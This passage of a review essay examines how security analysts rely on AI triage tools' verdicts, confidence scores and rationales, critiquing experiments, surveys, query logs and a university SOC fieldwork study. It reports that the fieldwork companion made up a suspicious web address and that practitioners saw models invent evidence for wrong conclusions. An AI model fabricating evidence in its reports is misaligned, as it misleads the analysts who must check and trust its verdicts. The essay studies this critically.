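*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) came closer to separating confidence scores from rationales. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each triage 16 simulated alerts. The AI's recommendation came with one of four displays, and each participant used every display for four alerts.

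The first display showed the AI's confidence as a bar. The second showed a rationale of two or three sentences. The third showed a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth showed the confidence bar and let participants open a rationale below it.

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
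|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

If these results hold up, confidence scores and rationales are more useful together than separately. A participant who sees a low score can open the rationale and look for the weak point, which neither display allows on its own.

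However, every display included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of them was better than the recommendation alone. Rajhans also doesn't separate the alerts where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. If the AI was usually right, a display could have raised accuracy just by making people follow it more. The displays rank in the same order on trust as on accuracy, which fits that explanation. Rajhans calls the trust scores "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about general trust in automation.

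Rajhans writes that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically. This would be important evidence of overreliance, but Rajhans gives no figures for it. Participants changed their first judgement after reading the explanation in 12% of cases with the confidence bar and 23% with the combined display. Rajhans calls the changes with the combined display "justified", but the measure includes every change, even from a right answer to a wrong one.

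The reported statistics are also surprisingly strong for such a small experiment. With four alerts per display, a participant can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so luck alone should make the scores vary a lot. If answers were independent and the alerts equally hard, the test statistic for the difference in accuracy would be around 3, which is barely significant, but Rajhans reports 18.4. Such a high value is possible if most participants got the same alerts right and the same ones wrong, but then the result depends heavily on which 16 alerts they saw. Rajhans does advise caution because of the small sample.

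### Assertive wording and frequent high confidence

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied how the presentation of a recommendation affects reliance on it. Participants triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. The tool expressed its confidence mainly through wording and visual emphasis, as many security products do. The researchers recorded participants' decisions and response times and occasionally asked them to explain their reasoning.

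Participants accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when explaining why. Runs of high-confidence recommendations led participants to accept more quickly and check less, though this change happened more slowly when confidence varied. Participants who saw a misleading recommendation early tended to stay sceptical even after the tool had been right for some time.

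All of this is plausible, and the effect of wording is consistent with experiments on the public. But Malamas and Koutras don't state how many people took part, how large the effects were or whether they were statistically significant. They also included some participants who weren't professional analysts, without saying how many.

The design also makes the claims hard to test, because everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same tool behaviour. Assertive and hedged wording appeared on different alerts, so people may have accepted the assertive recommendations because those alerts were clearer. The claim about early errors has a similar problem, since everyone met the same misleading recommendations at the same point. Those who stayed sceptical may have been the ones who noticed the error, or who were more careful from the start. The paper is best read as a source of hypotheses,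 especially that analysts learn to stop checking an agent that nearly always reports high confidence.

### Trials of whole tools

Other experiments compare people with and without an AI tool. In October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, published a study of Dropzone AI, a commercial product that investigates alerts. It assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to investigate two alerts with or without the product. Those with the product scored 22% higher for accuracy and finished 45% faster on the first alert, and scored 29% higher and finished 61% faster on the second. Dropzone supported the study, though the association states that the company did not influence its content.

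The study's two alerts are too few to show much about reliance, and both may have favoured people who accepted the AI's conclusions. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the study focused on escalated alerts that need a person to confirm a malicious finding. One concerned unauthorised access to cloud storage, and the other a series of failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords. The association's announcement doesn't mention any alerts on which the AI was wrong. If there were none, the higher accuracy could come from better judgement or from accepting correct answers, and it is unclear whether the product's confidence and explanations contributed.

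ContextBuddy, a research tool, imitates how analysts choose context for an alert and presents evidence for and against an attack. It doesn't recommend a verdict, so analysts have no wrong verdict to accept. Thirteen non-experts classified alerts with and without the tool, and their accuracy was 21.1% higher with it (p = 0.008). Simulated analysts improved much less, by 2.5% on one set of network data and 9% on another, but their accuracy was measured differently.

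The study had only 13 participants, none of them experts, so its results are preliminary, but they suggest that showing people evidence can help them even without a verdict. An experiment outside security supports showing both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the odds of accepting a wrong AI answer were 1.7 times as high with one-sided explanations as with explanations that argued for and against the answer.

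### The trial still missing

None of these experiments varied confidence scores and rationales independently while counting how often analysts accepted right and wrong verdicts. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned an experiment that would do part of this. Participants would triage the same set of alerts with each of the three displays from the simulation, without learning whether their decisions were right. The main outcomes would be misses, false alarms and their total cost. But none of the displays includes a rationale, the aligned display changes several things at once, and participants could remember alerts from one display to the next.

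A trial that answers the question would need at least five groups, all with the same alerts in the same order:

| Group | Verdict | Confidence score | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

Comparing group 3 with group 2 would show the effect of the confidence score, and comparing group 4 with group 2 would show the effect of the rationale. Group 5 would show whether the score and rationale work better together, as Rajhans's results suggest, or whether a persuasive rationale leads analysts to ignore a low score. Group 1 would show which errors analysts would have made anyway.

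Researchers outside security have already tested parts of this design. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school admission questions with the help of an AI. They were right 72.5% of the time when they saw explanations written by a language model, compared with 47.0% when they saw predicted probabilities and 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles. Well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20%, and miscalibrated scores improved it by 2%. The experiment with analysts could therefore include a sixth group that sees a constant score of 0.9, to test whether analysts notice that the score is uninformative.

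The wrong verdicts should be the agent's own mistakes, shown with the confidence scores and rationales it produced for them. If researchers planted an error, they would have to choose its score, and the result would depend on that choice. A score of 0.5 on every planted error would make confidence scores look very useful, while a score of 0.95 would make them look harmful. The rationale should appear beside the verdict, or the software should record whether analysts open it, as Rajhans's software did.

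Experiments need to set analysts' pay as carefully as they design the display. When 95% of benign verdicts are right, analysts do best by accepting them unread unless the penalty for a miss is more than 19 times the penalty for a false alarm. A trial with a lower ratio, like Bono's, rewards analysts for not checking. For a fair test, the penalty for a miss should be high enough that a confidence score or a quick look at the evidence can change the best decision.

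The share of attacks among the alerts also affects analysts' results. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants classified simulated alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The 86% group had 47% lower median precision (the share of alarms they called real that were real) and was 40% slower, but recognised about the same share of the real attacks. Precision falls when attacks are rarer, even if analysts judge alerts equally well, so a trial should instead report how often analysts accept right verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones.

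Researchers could also ask analysts to explain their decisions on a few alerts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 full-time analysts judged six cases from their own SOC without AI advice. They were right about 83% of the cases, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause of the alarm. Neither experience nor self-confidence predicted who explained the alarms correctly. An analyst who accepts a correct AI verdict may therefore not understand the alert. Asking for explanations would show whether analysts understand an alert better after reading a rationale or simply repeat it.

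The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose a confidence score reduces the share of wrong benign verdicts that analysts accept from 46% to 31%. A trial would need about 160 decisions on wrong benign verdicts with the score and 160 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction. The aware group in Bono made 56 such decisions. If each analyst faced four wrong benign verdicts, the trial would need at least 80 analysts, and more if some analysts are consistently more trusting than others. Testing whether a rationale changes the effect of the score would take roughly four times as many decisions for an effect of the same size.

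Keeping errors realistically rare makes each session longer. If 95% of benign verdicts are correct, an analyst has to review 80 of them to encounter four wrong ones, which would take about two and a half hours at the pace of Bono's aware group. A SOC could collect the decisions with less extra work during normal operations by randomly showing or hiding the confidence score and the rationale on live alerts. A second team would then reinvestigate a sample of the closed alerts, without access to the agent's output, to establish which verdicts were wrong.

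## What analysts say and do in working security teams

In a working SOC, researchers usually don't know which verdicts were wrong, so they can't measure overreliance as they would in an experiment. They can instead ask analysts what they want from an AI tool or examine records of how analysts used one.

### What practitioners write about reliability and checking

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied what security practitioners write about language models on Reddit. They searched nine cybersecurity forums and analysed 892 relevant posts from December 2022 to September 2025, 863 of them from one forum. Two researchers coded posts independently until they agreed closely on every category, then one of them coded the rest. The posters are anonymous, so the team couldn't confirm their jobs.

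| Topic | Favourable posts | Unfavourable posts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |

The most common complaint about reliability, made in 25 posts, was that models make things up. One poster gave a model an invented malware name and received a description of the malware. Another wrote that a model can invent evidence for a wrong conclusion. An analyst who reads a rationale containing invented evidence without opening the records would think it well supported.

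Ten posts complained about having to check and correct the output. One poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting a model as handling incidents. By contrast, a senior analyst reported that the average time to triage an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two. These are individual accounts of different tools, so they don't show which experience is typical.

Most posters wanted a person to make the final decision, and only five posts described systems that handled whole classes of routine work on their own. Triage and incident response were mentioned most often overall, but they accounted for only 18% of posts about tools already in use, compared with 28% for writing scripts and queries and 26% for reports and documentation. Nath and colleagues suggest that analysts prefer tasks they can control and check easily.

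Eighteen posts nevertheless praised the tools for removing false alarms. One poster's tool reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. But the poster sees only the alerts that remain, so this praise doesn't show that the discarded ones were all false alarms.

Practitioners had doubts about explanations before language models arrived. Mink and colleagues (2023) studied practitioners' views of older machine-learning detection tools and their explanations, with 18 participants from several organizations, according to a comparison in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The tools often lacked explanations with enough context to act on. Nath and colleagues recall that practitioners at that time also expected machine learning to make missed attacks more common, and report being surprised to find so much praise for language models'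 filtering.

### What explanations analysts ask for

For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Nine of the interviewees triaged alerts, eleven responded to incidents, and four were threat hunters or senior analysts. Survey participants saw pictures of dashboards with confidence scores, attack timelines and the features that had influenced a model. Some interviewees also judged explanations written by a language model.

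Analysts asked for a short summary, the main signs of an attack and clear next steps. They also wanted context from their own organization, such as the user's role, the importance of the machine and similar past incidents. They had little use for details of how the model works during triage. Some of the information they asked for would make a verdict easier to check, since an analyst can quickly look up a domain or a past incident. Next steps save time but don't help an analyst check whether the verdict is right.

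Participants weren't satisfied with a confidence score alone. One SOC manager said a percentage would mean more "if I have some context about how that percentage was generated", such as the logs or past incidents behind a 92% score. But participants rarely mentioned using the "prediction uncertainty" fields during live work, and said they would look first at the key findings and recommended actions.

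Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This could be sensible if the explanations make errors easier to find and correct, but a good explanation could also lead analysts to overlook errors. The survey and interviews recorded what analysts said they would accept, so these data can't show which happens during triage.

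The study's "trust-explainability curve" has the same limitation. The researchers rated interview statements for trust and for the amount of explanation they described, then plotted the averages. Trust was highest with a moderate amount of explanation. If an analyst said they would trust a system that gave a quick summary of the threat, that counted as high trust, whether or not such summaries would improve their decisions. In the meal experiment described earlier, text explanations raised people's ratings of the system's reliability without clearly helping them reject its wrong suggestions. Analysts' requests are therefore a good guide to what they will use, but weak evidence of what will make them more accurate.

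### What analysts ask a language model

Records of actual queries avoid some of the problems of interviews. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organizations' systems, and had volunteered to try the model.

In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command did. In another 22%, they asked the model to write or improve text, and 11% concerned code and search patterns. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, but the most common tasks stayed the same when Singh and colleagues left out the ten heaviest users. They conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. They recommend that investigation tools present evidence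 rather than recommendations.

CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by the Australian science agency, describes this as a preference for evidence and context, but the conditions of the trial may explain much of it. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's alerts or logs, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so an analyst who wanted a verdict would have had to describe the alert without confidential details. The queries therefore show little about how the same analysts would treat a verdict shown beside every alert.

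Even when analysts asked only what a command did, GPT-4 often offered a judgement, pointing out suspicious behaviour, describing the risks and recommending what to do next. Singh and colleagues didn't systematically code these answers or measure their effect on decisions. Some analysts may have asked for an explanation and also adopted the model's judgement.

### An AI companion that drafts the report

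*It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports fieldwork on what analysts did with an AI system's verdicts on live alerts. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one tool to another and little of it deciding whether an alert was a real attack.

They built an AI companion to do the repetitive part. It looks up suspicious addresses in threat databases, searches the logs for the internal machine involved, and identifies the machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommendation. It can read data but can't close alerts or change any system, and the analyst edits the report and makes the decision. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou's *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* describes an earlier test in which the researchers worked eight alerts with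 and without the companion. The times they list total 36% less with it.

Other analysts could use the companion from 29 April 2026, and the study covers the 108 alerts they ran through it by the end of July. SOC managers gave access only to more experienced analysts, who were less likely to miss its mistakes. Six people used it, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 alerts.

In the first four weeks, analysts used the companion on 1.4% of the SOC's alerts. Its early drafts reported the results of each lookup as text, and analysts were unwilling to rely on those results even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating the queries by hand. On 28 May, the researchers made the companion attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. Its model could write only text, so it couldn't have invented the image. In the last four weeks, analysts used the companion on 47.9% of alerts.

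The companion changed in other ways too. Analysts could write their own instructions for how it should investigate and arrange the report, and in July the researchers added a new default layout. The study measured how closely each final report matched the draft, on a scale where even a report written from scratch scores about 50%. The median score was 70% with the original instructions, 94% with the new layout and 98% with analysts' own instructions.

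None of this was a controlled comparison. Analysts chose which alerts to give the companion, and only three of the 108 predate the screenshots. But neither the screenshots nor the new layout changed how the companion reached its verdicts, so analysts can start relying on a tool much more even when it has not become more accurate.

### How analysts checked the companion's work

A screenshot can confirm that a threat database returned a certain result, but not that the companion looked up the right address or searched the right hours. Analysts kept at least some of the companion's screenshots in 95 reports, but the SOC's reports normally include screenshots, so keeping them doesn't prove that the analysts examined them.

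There is better evidence that analysts did some checking. They added their own screenshots to 51 reports, and on 12 alerts they filled in information that the companion's tools had failed to find. They sent follow-up messages on only 17 alerts. In one of these messages, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from, which revealed that the companion had made it up.

The next table compares the companion's verdicts with the analysts' final ones. Some of the cells are calculated from other counts in the study.

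| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 alerts) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed many of the uncertain verdicts and some of the malicious ones, but they accepted all 38 benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated the companion's alerts. Analysts who simply trusted benign verdicts would also have accepted all 38, and in the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts accepted 46% of the wrong benign verdicts they saw. The study's suggestion that its analysts didn't trust the AI blindly is fair for malicious and uncertain verdicts, but the study has no comparable evidence for benign ones.

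Local knowledge explains many of the changes to uncertain verdicts. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule, for a service that makes a computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often use such services, but the companion could not look this up. Its uncertainty was useful here because it left the decision to people who knew more.

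On 26 alerts, analysts deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have resolved the doubt first. But a supervisor who later wants to recheck doubtful cases can't find them from the reports, because the uncertainty is recorded only in the companion's logs.

One analyst said the companion saved ten minutes per alert. That analyst's median recorded time with it was 20.6 minutes, and they had earlier estimated 8 minutes for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The recorded time includes interruptions, so the companion may still have saved time, but the records don't confirm it. Two other heavy users had median times of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, slightly below or well below their estimates for manual work. Towards the end, one of these two said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

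Routine use like this could change what analysts pay attention to. Singh and Mulgund report in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that explanations draw attention away from the original alert, and that whether people override the AI depends partly on how well they could defend the decision. An analyst who vaguely suspects that a well-documented benign verdict is wrong may therefore accept it, because accepting it is easier to defend than overriding it.

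### The case for trust based on visible reasoning

Companies that sell AI for SOCs argue that analysts have good reason to trust it when they can see its evidence. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an executive's article for Exaforce in Help Net Security, makes a strong version of this case. In the article, the AI begins as an assistant that investigates an alert, presents its evidence and recommends an action for an analyst to approve. It records every step. Once it has been accurate for long enough on one type of alert, the team lets it act alone on that type, within limits the team sets.

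In the article's example, a customer's cloud account showed suspicious activity. Exaforce's product traced it to an address belonging to a shared employee workspace, which the customer could quickly confirm. A rationale like this gives the analyst a specific fact to check. According to the article, the customer now investigates alerts in 95% less time, but this is a vendor's account of its own product, with no comparison group.

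Prophet Security, which sells an AI SOC analyst platform, argues in *Why Explainability of AI SOC Analyst Platforms is Important* that analysts end up redoing investigations an AI can't explain, because they constantly review and hand over each other's work. *Better AI, Not Less AI*, a blog post from the technology company WWT, claims that reasons and a confidence level together show analysts how much weight to give a recommendation. That is true only if the confidence level is lower when the verdict is wrong.

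Some practitioners with no obvious product to sell make similar arguments. One analyst in the fieldwork said they would need to see how the companion had reached its conclusion before trusting it more. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *LLMs in the Security Operations Center* (2026), proposes that the model list several possible explanations for an alert and the evidence that would distinguish them, leaving the choice to the analyst. It also warns against automatically closing every alert above a single confidence cutoff.

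The fieldwork supports part of the vendors' case, because analysts used the companion far more once they could see that its evidence was real. But greater use benefits a vendor whether or not decisions improve. Exaforce's argument also depends on an accurate record of past verdicts, which the analysts' approvals can't provide. If a convincing rationale leads an analyst to approve a wrong verdict, the record will count it as correct.

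### Why teams rarely learn that a benign verdict was wrong

Analysts often discover that a malicious verdict was wrong when they investigate it. But when they accept a wrong benign verdict, the team learns of the error only if the attack triggers another alert, causes visible damage or turns up in a later review.

An agent looks more reliable than it is when analysts accept its wrong benign verdicts and the missed attacks don't come to light. Suppose it returns 200 benign verdicts, ten of them wrong, and analysts accept them all. If only one of the ten attacks is later discovered, the agent appears to have been right 99.5% of the time, although its true accuracy was 95%. Undiscovered errors also make confidence scores hard to judge. If all the accepted verdicts at 0.7 and 0.9 appear to have been right, the team can't tell whether verdicts with the higher score are safer to accept.

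Few SOCs have time to look for these errors. In a survey by Dropzone AI, described in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, teams never investigated or validated 55% of alerts, and only 2% of organizations said they fully investigated every alert. Dropzone sells automated investigations, so it has an interest in showing that people can't keep up. The survey doesn't measure how often teams recheck closed alerts, but teams that leave half their alerts uninvestigated are unlikely to recheck many of the others.

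The missing checks would take a lot of work. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of an agent's benign verdicts are wrong, a team would have to recheck 299 randomly chosen ones and find no errors. This would take about 75 hours at 15 minutes each, which is how long one analyst in the fieldwork estimated a usual alert takes. Getting the same assurance for two confidence levels would require a separate sample for each. Even if a recheck had found all 38 benign verdicts in the fieldwork correct, the companion's true error rate on such verdicts could still be as high as 7.6%.
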